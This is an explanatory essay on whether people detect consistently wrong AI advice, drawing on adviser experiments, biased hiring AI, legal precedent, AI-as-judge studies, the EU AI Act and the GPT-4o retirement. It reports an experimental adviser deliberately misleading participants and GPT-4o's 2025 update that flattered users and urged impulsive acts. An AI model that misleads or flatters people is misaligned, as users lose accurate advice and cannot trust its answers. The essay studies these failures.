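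Waiting is risky when mistakes are dangerous, and 100 checked cases is a lot of evidence. But participants in this experiment at least had a change to detect. If an aid has made the same error since the first day of training, the error is part of the baseline, and watching for a decline won't reveal it.

### An adviser that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether people notice a steadily wrong AI, and inattention was not the problem in that test. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. The questions were hard, and in the first experiment participants got 49% right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, one at a time, and could change their answer after each conversation.

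In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. It agreed with the participant's own answer in two of the four, so participants couldn't judge its accuracy from how often it agreed with them. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer. Only some participants learned the right answer after each conversation. The researchers warned everyone in the instructions that the adviser might be wrong.

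The last three columns of the table show how many people the adviser persuaded in the fifth conversation, grouped by its record in the first four.

| Experiment | People deciding | Adviser | Saw right answers | Always right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 | GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 106 | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
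| 3 | 97 | GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | 103 | One-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3 | 114 | One-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4 | 140 | GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | 123 | Another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

With feedback, people followed an adviser with a good record far more than one with a bad record. Without feedback, the record made no significant difference, and chance could easily produce the gap between 48% and 38% in Experiment 3. People couldn't tell the adviser that was always wrong from the one that was always right, and they did not prefer the wrong one.

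The percentages vary so much between experiments mainly because the fifth question differed. In Experiments 1 and 2 it was one the participant felt unsure about. If $c$ is a person's confidence in their answer, from 0 to 1, Jones and colleagues put the probability that they would switch by chance at

$$\frac{1-c}{2}$$

In Experiment 1, 61% of participants followed an adviser they had just seen fail four times, well above the average of 40% expected by chance. In Experiment 3, the fifth question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The chance of switching was then about 3%.

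The 67% in Experiment 3 is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. After seeing the adviser be right four times, two thirds of these participants gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of on its advice. Only 38% did so among people who had the same adviser but no feedback. Feedback protected participants from the bad adviser but made them more likely to follow the good adviser's first mistake.

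### Why the record didn't register

Participants without feedback were still somewhat sensitive to falsehood. In the early conversations of Experiment 3, which were about questions they felt sure of, the language model overcame their disagreement 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 48% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. But they didn't go on to distrust the model, which was just as persuasive in the fifth conversation whatever had come before. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the model was unreliable.

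Their ratings are consistent with this. In Experiment 2, people said that the always-wrong adviser made false statements more often than the always-right one (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale), yet they followed both about equally. In Experiment 1, where people received feedback, they rated the always-wrong adviser only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability at the end, although most had just taken its advice in the fifth conversation.

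A simple model of learning accounts for much of this. Suppose a person's past experience of chatbots amounts to $R$ right answers in $N$ cases, and they now see $r$ right answers in $n$ new ones. A natural estimate of the chance that the next answer is right is

$$\frac{R + r}{N + n}$$

Someone who remembers 18 right answers out of 20 starts with an estimate of 90%. Four more right answers raise it only to 92%, while four wrong ones lower it to 75%, so this person might still take advice from an adviser whose four answers were all wrong. Without feedback, $r$ and $n$ are unknown and the estimate stays at 90%. This matches the finding that trust in the language models was high from the first conversation and mostly fell when it changed.

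The model makes the participants seem more reasonable than they were in one respect. If errors are independent, an adviser that is right 90% of the time has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing four times in a row. After four failures, a careful person should suspect that this adviser is different from the chatbots they remember. The model also doesn't explain why feedback raised trust in the good adviser so much in Experiment 3, unless people start with less faith in a chatbot when it contradicts something they are sure of.

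An adviser that is always wrong on questions with two possible answers is, in principle, as useful as one that is always right, because anyone who spots the pattern can pick the other answer. A garage customer can likewise subtract System A's 3-day error. Feedback makes it possible to spot the pattern, but most participants in Experiment 1 still followed the adviser on the fifth question. Four wrong answers may have been too few to convince them that the fifth would also be wrong.

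Participants also learned little from feedback about why an adviser was failing. In Experiment 1, they rated honest mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and instructions to mislead them (5.9) as about equally likely explanations for the always-wrong adviser's errors. The adviser was following instructions to mislead them, so people who notice a misaligned system's errors may still attribute them to incompetence.

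### Human advisers and the limits of the experiments

In Experiment 4, some participants got their advice from another participant instead of a language model. Across all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with the human 65%. A perfect record helped the model (90%, versus 55% for a mixed record) but made no significant difference for humans (51% versus 45%).

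Jones and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that people think language models are more deterministic than humans, and so give more weight to a model's past behaviour when predicting what it will do next. But the human advisers also argued badly. They had to defend positions that the researchers had assigned to them, on subjects they might know nothing about, and they made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which their assigned answer was right, compared with 5% for the model. Listeners who heard a human defend a right answer with false claims had some reason not to give the human credit for it. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how people would treat a competent human expert.

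The experiments have other limits. Participants earned no money for right answers, so they may have had little reason to argue. Each person had five short conversations in one sitting, which is little like using the same chatbot for months. Experiments 1 to 3 used only students at one American university. Experiment 4 used a broader sample of US adults but had no group without feedback. Participants received either authoritative feedback or none, while real users pick up hints from friends, news stories and their own results.

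An adviser can be wrong every time without erring in the same direction. The wrong answers in these experiments were about unrelated puzzles, so they had no common theme for people to notice. An AI that overestimates every repair by 3 days gives its users more of a pattern to find, provided they learn how long the repairs took.

Whether people notice steady errors depends on the field. Drivers and weather forecasters find out within hours or days whether a prediction was right. Jones and colleagues point out that financial, dietary and career advice may take far longer to prove right or wrong. The outcome of a job application or a business decision depends on so much else that a failure doesn't clearly count against the adviser. Many historical, political and personal questions never get a decisive answer, and neither does the question of whether a bank or an employer was right to turn an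 applicant away.

### Professionals and errors that always go one way

There is only weak evidence that expertise makes up for missing feedback. In the adviser experiments, people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were no harder to mislead on it, though people who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or one that consistently discriminated. The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI's advice, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions but not nationality bias.

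The professionals took the advice only about 55% of the time, so their equal treatment of the two AIs doesn't prove that they followed blindly. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that they largely ignored it, in line with their own discriminatory preferences. Some may have noticed the bias and agreed with it. In either case, a person checking an AI's decisions catches a steady error only if they don't share it.

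Participants in a University of Washington hiring experiment chose three of five candidates to interview, first without AI and then with AI advice that was racially neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that the four qualified candidates had equal credentials. According to HCAMag's *Is your AI hiring system making you racist?*, the participants mirrored the AI's bias instead of correcting it.

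With equally qualified candidates, no single recommendation is wrong, so there is nothing to catch in any one case. The bias exists only in the total. Suppose an AI chooses between two equally good candidates, one from each of two groups, and picks the one from the favoured group 60% of the time. After $n$ such choices, the share that a fair AI would give to that group varies around 50% with a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. For 60% to lie two standard deviations away,

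$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 0.5}{0.1}\right)^2 = 100$$

A manager who sees five such pairs a month would need 20 months to detect the bias, and would have to keep count. The company's head office, with thousands of decisions on file, could find the same bias in an afternoon if someone checked.

People in medicine have more chances to find out the correct answer, and the results there are mixed. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals. They were far more likely to make the right decision when an AI gave them correct advice, but wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were unaided. Trainees and non-specialists were more likely to agree with wrong advice, and people deferred more when an answer was harder to verify. Explanations from the AI did not reliably help and sometimes increased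 trust in wrong answers.

Physicians in real clinics may behave differently. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some doctors received help from a chatbot before seeing a patient. A classifier could barely tell their notes from those of doctors without the chatbot. This is good evidence that the doctors didn't copy its conclusions wholesale, since copying should have made their notes look different. It doesn't show whether they would have noticed a steady error, because the comparison measured the chatbot's influence, not its mistakes.

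Some professionals do notice steady errors. In *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, which is based on interviews with health workers in the UK, a biomedical scientist described discovering that an AI was under-reading certain cell abnormalities in patients from minority groups. The team then had to "double-check everything". This error may have come to light because staff can usually check a doubtful blood sample under a microscope.

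## How the law weighs settled answers against right ones

When a judge decides what a law means, later events rarely prove the answer right or wrong, and the losing side often goes on disagreeing. Lawyers have therefore argued for centuries about when a court should keep a possibly wrong answer because people already know it and have planned around it.

### Why courts follow past decisions

A precedent is a past decision that courts follow when the same question comes up again. Lawyers call this practice stare decisis, Latin for "to stand by things decided." Lower courts must follow the decisions of higher ones. A country's highest court normally follows its own past decisions too, but it can overrule them, meaning it declares they are no longer law. The choice is hard when a court thinks its earlier decision was a mistake, because precedent would make no difference if the court followed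 only the decisions it agreed with.

If courts follow a doubtful precedent, people can rely on it when they sign a contract or work out their taxes. Following it also makes two people with the same dispute more likely to get the same answer from different judges, and limits what a judge can do on a whim. As Schietzelt notes in *Wrong Enough to Fix*, the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wanted to stop the law from wavering "with every new judge's opinion". William Cranch, who published early decisions of the US Supreme Court, saw every reported case as "a check upon the judge".

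### Brandeis's condition

The best-known defence of settled answers comes from a judge who wanted to overturn a precedent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Burnet v. Coronado Oil & Gas Co* (1932). The federal government had taxed an oil company's profits from land leased from Oklahoma, which used its share of the oil to pay for schools. Ten years earlier, in *Gillespie v. Oklahoma*, the Court had barred the state from taxing profits from leased Native American land because the Court saw the lease as a tool of the federal government. Five justices followed *Gillespie* and struck down the federal tax.

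The other four thought Gillespie was wrong. Less than a year earlier, the Court had allowed a federal tax on profits from very similar leases in Texas. The main difference was that a Texas company owned the oil while it was still underground, and an Oklahoma company owned it only once it came out.

One of the four, Louis Brandeis, wrote a separate dissent. He accepted that following precedent is usually wise, because in most matters it is more important that a rule "be settled than that it be settled right". He thought this was commonly true even of serious errors, but only "provided correction can be had by legislation". Congress can rewrite a tax statute that the Court has misread, but correcting a misreading of the Constitution takes an amendment, which needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. Brandeis counted only two amendments that had reversed decisions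 of the Court, and the one that allowed a federal income tax took eighteen years of campaigning. He therefore wanted the Court to correct itself in constitutional cases by "trial and error", as scientists do.

The reasoning depends on how long an error lasts. Suppose a wrong rule costs the public $h$ a year, a legislature would take $T$ years to fix it, and overruling it today would upset plans worth $D$. If legislation itself causes little disruption, because lawmakers can announce a change in advance, the court should keep the rule when

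$$hT < D$$

Suppose a legal error does \$2 million of harm a year ($h$) and overruling it costs \$10 million ($D$). A misread statute that Congress fixes in three years does \$6 million of harm, so the court should leave it alone. A constitutional error that lasts eighteen years does \$36 million of harm, so the court should overrule it.

Brandeis applied the same test to English courts, writing that they could follow precedent strictly because Parliament was free to correct any mistake. He thought precedent also suited American states whose constitutions were easy to amend. But Schauer notes in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* that Britain gave up absolute precedent in 1966. The power to correct an error may not be enough if a busy legislature seldom uses it.

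He also gave less protection to decisions that turned on facts, such as whether a tax really interferes with a state's work, because the court may have had poor evidence or conditions may have changed. In one of Schietzelt's examples, the Court held in 1915 that films were not part of the press, so states could censor them. It reversed itself in 1952, partly because the earlier decision dated from the era of silent films.

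Strang and Poole (2008), in *The Historical (In)Accuracy of the Brandeis Dichotomy*, dispute Brandeis's claim that the Court had always overruled constitutional precedents more freely than others. They argue that the Court had treated all precedents alike and that Brandeis invented the distinction. They don't dispute his policy argument, which doesn't depend on the history. The error he complained about lasted another six years, until the Court overruled both Gillespie and Burnet in 1938.

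### Kozel's theory and its critics

Brandeis did not explain how sure a court must be that its earlier answer was wrong. This matters because judges read constitutions differently. Some look for the original meaning, for example, while others give more weight to present conditions. Kozel (2017), in *Settled Versus Right*, argues that under current American practice, judges' views on whether to keep a precedent tend to depend on whether they think it was right. He says in the University of Notre Dame's *Professor Kozel examines how precedent can bring consistency to the Court* that the Constitution should be more than the opinions of whichever justices are in office.

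Kozel's solution, as Lain describes it in *Mostly Settled, but Right for Now*, is for judges to ignore how wrong a precedent seems, how much harm they think it does and how well it fits with other decisions. They could still overrule it if courts can't apply it in practice or if it rests on false facts, and they would consider how far people have relied on it. He makes an exception for extraordinary harm, which would cover the 1896 decision that permitted racial segregation.

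Telling judges to disregard the size of an error makes more sense when nobody can check which answer is right. A new majority can't test whether its answer is more accurate than the one it replaces, and if it isn't, the country has been disrupted for nothing. The argument would be much weaker for the garage's repair estimates, which anyone can compare with the number of days the repairs took.

Kozel does not think that precedent should always win. Kozel (2013), in *The Rule of Law and the Perils of Precedent*, describes two costs. A citizen with a good argument starts at a disadvantage if the court has already rejected it, and a court that follows a precedent against its own best reading of the Constitution weakens another public source of law. He recommends a presumption in favour of precedent that is "meaningful but measured". He also doubts that judges can work out case by case whether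 a particular precedent helps the rule of law. In 1992, for example, the Supreme Court kept the core of its abortion decision Roe v. Wade, partly to protect its own standing. Kozel found it unclear why prolonging an arguable error on such an important question would strengthen the rule of law. (The Court overruled both decisions in 2022.)

Lain admires the theory but doubts that it would restrain a determined court. In Payne v. Tennessee (1991), the Supreme Court allowed juries in death-penalty trials to hear about the victim's character and the family's suffering, which it had forbidden in 1987 and again in 1989. By 1991 the Court had two new justices, but neither the law nor the facts had changed. Kozel uses Payne as an example of what his theory should prevent. Yet the majority quoted a state court that called the old rule "an affront to the civilized members of the human race", which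 sounds a lot like extraordinary harm. The exception for such harm might just encourage judges to state their disagreement more strongly.

Other critics question how much stability precedent provides. Schauer cites studies which found that precedent rarely determines how Supreme Court justices decide. In *A Deliberative Democratic Theory of Precedent*, Staszewski (2023) says that following a mistaken decision arguably undermines the rule of law, and that precedent can't reliably support the rule of law because justices will always differ on when to overrule. Schietzelt describes seven considerations that Justice Kavanaugh drew from past cases, such as the quality of a precedent's reasoning and its age. Justices decide which of these are relevant and how much weight to give them, so a lawyer would struggle to predict the result.

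### Rules, standards and reliance

Precedent makes decisions easier to foresee partly by requiring courts to ignore some differences between cases, including relevant ones. Schauer rejects the usual explanation that precedent treats like cases alike, since no two cases are alike in every respect. In 1965 Justice Potter Stewart dissented when the Supreme Court recognised a right to use contraception. Eight years later he accepted that decision as binding and relied on it in Roe v. Wade, although contraception and abortion plainly differ.

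Lawmakers face a similar choice between rules and standards. A rule settles the answer in advance, while a standard states an aim and leaves an official to apply it afterwards. For example, a law could order lorry drivers to stop after nine hours at the wheel, or to stop when they are too tired to drive safely. The nine-hour rule gives the wrong answer for a driver who slept well and is still safe after ten hours, and for one who slept badly and is dangerous after six.

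Suppose the rule gives the wrong answer in 15% of roadside checks, while an inspector who applies the standard misjudges a driver's tiredness in 10%. The standard is more accurate. But if two inspectors make their mistakes independently, the probability that they agree about a driver is

$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$$

In the other 18% of checks, the result depends on which inspector the driver meets. Under the rule, all inspectors who see the same records agree, and a haulage firm can plan its routes months ahead. Whether that is worth 5 extra wrong answers in every 100 depends mostly on how many of those errors involve an exhausted driver staying on the road. Lawmakers can also combine the two by setting a fixed limit for everyone and a general ban on driving while dangerously tired.

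Under the European Union's principle of legal certainty, rules must be clear and precise enough for people to foresee how they will apply. A related principle protects legitimate expectations, which arise when an authority gives someone precise, unconditional and consistent assurances. In the Mulder case (1988), a Dutch farmer had accepted a European payment to stop selling milk for five years. When he wanted to start again, he could not get a quota because quotas were based on sales in a year when he had sold nothing. The Court of Justice ruled that the authorities could not exclude him for having stopped selling under their scheme.

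Under these principles, officials can still change a policy for the future, and an assurance that conflicts with the law normally creates no legitimate expectation. An authority can often correct a rule and still be fair to people who relied on it by giving them notice, a transition period or an exception. An AI developer could do much the same for users who have learned how an old version behaves.

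### Programs that predict court decisions

Some lawyers hope algorithms could make courts more consistent. *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making* (Bex and Prakken, 2021) examines programs that forecast court decisions. Several use the wording of case documents to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights will find a violation, with scores between 75% and 80%. Another correctly predicted 70% of US Supreme Court decisions from details such as the date and the type of case, which have nothing to do with who ought to win.

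Bex and Prakken explain that a judge can't infer from a program's 80% accuracy that most colleagues would probably follow its prediction in a particular case. The program might always be right on the 60% of cases that are easy and do no better than a coin toss on the other 40%. Its overall accuracy would then be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, but its accuracy in hard cases would be only 0.5. The judge would have to study the case to find out whether it is hard, and after that would have little use for the prediction.

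Bex and Prakken's *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?* deals with consistency. A country could make all its judges decide the same case the same way by ordering them to follow one program. But the program would have learned from past decisions, some of them wrong. Once every judge followed it, its measured accuracy would rise to 100%, because it would be predicting decisions it had determined. Its mistakes would then tend to become the law. Treating similar cases alike is harder, since a program that works from wording may miss a small but legally important difference.

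A better argument for these programs is that they might reduce the total number of wrong decisions. Bex and Prakken compare this with a bank that uses statistics to decide on loans. The bank wants to limit its losses over thousands of customers, while each customer wants it to consider their own circumstances. Bex and Prakken see no objection in principle to using a program if the legal system aims to minimise errors and the program is shown to do so. But they believe that most legal procedures aim at justice in the individual case, which requires a judge to look at all the relevant facts.

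Reducing the total number of wrong decisions and doing justice to each person conflict less than they seem to, because every wrong decision is an injustice to somebody. A person might still want a hearing even if judges who listen to individual stories make more mistakes. It would also be hard to prove that a program makes fewer errors, since researchers would mostly have to score it against the decisions of the judges it was meant to improve on.

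In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Afrouzi objects even to a program that accurately predicts a good judge's decisions, because a valid judgment needs legal reasons and the program's output would come from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. Bex and Prakken likewise conclude that only a program's legal explanation could help a judge, however accurate its predictions have been.

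Berman, in *A Government of Laws and Not of Machines*, extends the worry from courts to the police and security services. She asks whether they should rely on machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in large amounts of data, even if it gave the right answer 99% of the time. People often can't understand how such a model produced its answer, so they can't plan around it. The model relies on correlations rather than causes, so its few errors fall on people arbitrarily. Its designers also make value judgments that outsiders can't see, such as how many false alarms to accept.

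Berman favours machine predictions where officials have broad discretion and false alarms do little damage, and opposes them where legal rules tightly constrain the decision. The police, for example, can largely choose which streets to patrol, but they need legal grounds to search a house. But officials with broad discretion seldom have to justify what they do, so a steady error in a patrol model could go unnoticed for longer than one in a search that a court reviews.

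### Language models as judges

Experiments suggest that language models stick to legal rules more closely than human judges do. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal from an earlier experiment with 31 US federal judges. Some versions made the defendant more sympathetic, and in some the lower court had departed from precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges responded to sympathy, at least at the margins.

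In a later experiment, judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, which reports an April 2026 lecture by Posner, the judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, while the AI models applied the law consistently and without error. The judges were also somewhat more likely to follow the law when it was a rule than when it was a standard, but the difference was not statistically significant.

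Consistency and accuracy seem to go together here partly because the researchers counted the answer given by the legal rules as correct. A judge who bends a rule for a good reason is therefore marked wrong. According to a Washington Post comment in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, the result could show either the judges' fallibility or their wisdom. Posner points out that law students apply rules as rigidly as the models do, and few people would want students as judges.

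The models' consistency probably also depends on having a clear rule to apply. The 2024 models that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested were less consistent on appeals that had divided real judges.

*JusticeAxis* (2026) tests newer models for two opposite faults: applying a rule too rigidly, and using discretion without a legal basis.

| Model | Neither fault | Too rigid | Ungrounded discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
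| Gemma 4 31B | 34.4% | 20.3% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.7% | 14.8% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B with legal search | 80.5% | 18.0% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.4% | 11.7% | 21.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.4% | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.6% | 5.5% | 3.9% |

On their own, the open models failed mostly through ungrounded discretion, which would make a judge hard to predict. When Qwen could search legal sources, it almost stopped making this error, but its rigid answers were at least as common as before. Better access to the law seems to make a model follow rules more closely without helping it recognize when to make an exception.

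Standards pose a different problem because people disagree about what they require. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models' answers with people's on 25 questions about what is reasonable. The models' typical answers were often within the range of human judgments, but their answers varied far less. This should make a model's verdict easier to predict than a jury's. But a slight error in the model's typical answer would affect everyone in the same direction, whereas jurors with different views may partly cancel out each other's errors.

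### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems that reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and that "perform consistently in those respects" throughout their lives. High-risk systems include many used in hiring and lending, as well as those that help courts research and interpret the law. A system's instructions for use must state its accuracy and how the developer measured it. If a system keeps learning after release, the developer must also limit the risk that its biased outputs will shape its later inputs.

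The Act sets no general accuracy figure. Its word "consistently" applies to the level of performance, so it does not require a system to give the same answer to like cases. An update that kept accuracy at 90% but moved the mistakes to different cases could meet the consistency requirement, although users would have to relearn the system's weaknesses, like the players of the assembly-line game. A system with a steady error could also meet it, as long as its overall accuracy was appropriate.

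Under the Act's original timetable, Article 15 was to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

### Reasons, appeals and overruling

Courts can let some wrong answers stand because other people can find and correct them. Judges publish reasons, losing parties can appeal, and a higher court or a legislature can change the rule. AI systems have only some of these ways to correct mistakes.

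A language model can write out reasons, but Posner warns that those reasons may not have produced its decision. Judges' official reasons may also hide their motives, as the change of personnel before Payne suggests. But lawyers can quote a court's published reasons in the next case, and the court then has to follow them or explain why not. A chatbot doesn't have to do either with the reasons it gave an earlier user.

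Fluent reasons can also hide errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The models averaged 72% for factual correctness but less than 40% for legal reasoning, and the human examiners feared that the polished text would fool inexperienced lawyers. Newer models would probably do better. Another language model also graded the answers, but its marks differed substantially from the examiners', so it was not a reliable check.

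Asking the same model again is a weak form of appeal because it may well repeat a consistent error. An appeal needs a different decision maker with the power to change the result. An organisation can provide one by letting people take an AI's decision to a human, and the AI Act will entitle some of those people to an explanation of the AI's role in the decision. These measures help only if the reviewer can recognise the error and the rules of evidence allow a challenge. English courts, for instance, have long presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't.

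Overruling is the only thing that is easier with AI. A developer can release a new version that changes every user's answers overnight, while the income-tax amendment took eighteen years. But people harmed by an error usually can't make the developer fix it, and the developer may not know about it. The developer can also replace a system that works well without publishing its reasons or protecting anyone who relied on the old behaviour.

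Brandeis's condition therefore has to be checked for each system. A hospital that keeps a familiar model with a known weakness is like a court that has misread a statute, provided its staff record the mistakes and the developer will fix them. A bank has no such assurance that wrongly refused loans will be noticed and the model corrected. Its model's errors could last as long as a constitutional mistake, and unlike the oil companies, which could read Gillespie, its customers can't read the rule applied to them.

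## The replacement and return of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT overnight, and many users demanded GPT-4o back even though GPT-5 made fewer factual errors. Most of the reasons they gave concerned GPT-4o's warmth, the loss of choice or a belief that GPT-5 was worse, so their reaction may not show that they preferred a familiar AI to a more accurate one.

### The flattering update of April 2025

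GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model since May 2024, but its behaviour kept changing. In its first year, OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness under the same name.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how another update made the model sycophantic, or prone to flattering users and agreeing with them. The new version also endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause this, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

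OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

Restoring the earlier version corrected a fault, so this episode is weak evidence that people value predictability. But it shows how quickly people can notice some consistent faults. A reader can recognize flattery without knowing the right answer, but has to know or check the facts to catch a wrong date or a made-up quotation.

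### The switch to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), GPT-5's replies to typical ChatGPT requests, with web search on, were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. On prompts designed to provoke flattery, the share of flattering replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6%, although OpenAI didn't specify which older model scored 14.5%.

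Users would have noticed the change of tone in the first reply, but the gain in accuracy would have been hard to see. Someone who asks ten factual questions a week would get about one fewer wrong answer, and would have to check every answer to notice.

With GPT-5, ChatGPT also began using a router, a program that decided whether a quick model or a slower reasoning model would answer each request. For most users, this system replaced GPT-4o and four other models without warning. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Heath in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next* that OpenAI wanted to make ChatGPT simpler because ordinary users found it overwhelming to choose between models. Subscribers to the $200 Pro plan kept the old models, but OpenAI had not realised how many people on cheaper plans also cared which model they used.

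Complaints filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit almost immediately. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes some users who had lost a working routine and others who felt they had lost a companion. One user wrote, in a post with 10,000 upvotes, that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Fortune (2025) reports that others compared the new model's manner to that of an "overworked secretary".

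OpenAI reversed its decision within days. By August 12, all paying users could choose GPT-4o again, and Turley had promised not to remove it without notice, according to *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash* (Heath, 2025). Turley also said that use of ChatGPT had risen since GPT-5 came out. The protesters were therefore a minority, or at least most of them kept using ChatGPT while they complained.

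### The retirement in February 2026

Users who chose GPT-4o could still get answers from another model. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that could pass sensitive or emotional messages to a different model mid-conversation. People who had kept GPT-4o for emotional support could therefore be switched away from it while seeking that support. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Turley said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

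On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Its reasons were that newer models now had more personality and better support for creative work, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people wanted the old model. Free users couldn't choose it, and if one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option. Most people also use the default model, and some may have stopped choosing GPT-4o because of the switching. Even so, the figure suggests that few people still preferred it strongly enough to select it after six months with its successors.

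Even 0.1% of 100 million ChatGPT users is 100,000 people. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) counted posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026. Activity was highest around the February retirement, which OpenAI had announced in advance, rather than in August, when it had given no notice.

### What the protesters wrote

*Please, don’t kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) is the closest study of the first protest. It covers 1,482 English-language posts that 381 accounts published under the same hashtag over nine days in August 2025. Two researchers read every post and labelled it with whichever of ten themes applied.

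About 13% of posts expressed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, meaning reliance on GPT-4o as a tool, and 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion. Some posts expressed both. The 13% consists mostly of 143 posts about feeling respected, understood or more confident. Only 55 posts, or 3.7%, were about productivity, so the 13% doesn't measure how many people's work had suffered. The 27% evidently leaves out one of the themes Lai lists under relationships, treating the model as more than a tool, because that theme alone appears in 33% of posts.

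Lai also tested whether losing a choice turned private complaints into a protest about rights. A computer searched each post for phrases about lost choice, such as "no option", and for words about rights, such as "democracy". Rights language appeared in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned lost choice and 14.9% of the rest. The share was 51.6% in posts that described the change as forced or imposed, but there were only 31 of these. Language about grief and friendship showed no significant link with lost choice.

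Part of the link between complaints about lost choice and appeals to rights may come from overlap in the study's word lists. The phrases for lost choice include "removed without consent", and the words for rights include "consent" and "choice", so a single complaint could count as both. The study also can't show which came first, since someone who already thinks in terms of rights may be more likely to call a change forced.

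Lai compared the search results with the human coders' judgments and found that the search had also missed about 90% of the posts in which the coders saw a loss of choice. The comparison implies that the coders saw at least a hint of this complaint, such as anger at a sudden change, in about 45% of all posts, and an explicit version in about 23%. Lost choice may therefore have been a more common theme than companionship, even though many of the people campaigning for the model called it a friend.

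Neither share applies to ChatGPT users in general. People who post under #keep4o already want GPT-4o kept, and the ten most active accounts wrote 28% of the posts. People who preferred GPT-5, or who complained briefly and then adapted, would rarely appear in these posts.

Wu's study is much larger, with 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. Of the posts clear enough to classify, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or for opposing the changes. The table shows how common each reason was. A post could count towards two reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

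| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support and the relationship | 36.7% |
| Conversational style and quality of replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No adequate replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider social and ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personal support and shared history | 11.4% |
| Other | 1.6% |

These figures have the same bias towards committed supporters. The posts were classified by a language model, GPT-4o mini, which may have misread short or ironic ones. But the broad result agrees with Lai's. People cared most about the relationship and the manner of the replies, and many also objected to how OpenAI had treated them.

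### Warmth, quality and familiarity

People who miss a model may miss its qualities or just its familiarity. Blind comparisons help separate the two, because the judges don't know which model wrote each response and haven't lost a model they were used to.

Surge AI, which sells human evaluations of AI models, had 490 paid raters hold 850 conversations on personal topics such as dating advice and venting. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both answered each prompt, without labels. The raters preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and the rest were ties. Surge AI calls this a clear preference, but a gap that small could be due to chance. Raters noticed a problem with flattery in 9% of GPT-4o's conversations and 2% of GPT-5's, which supports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 flattered less.

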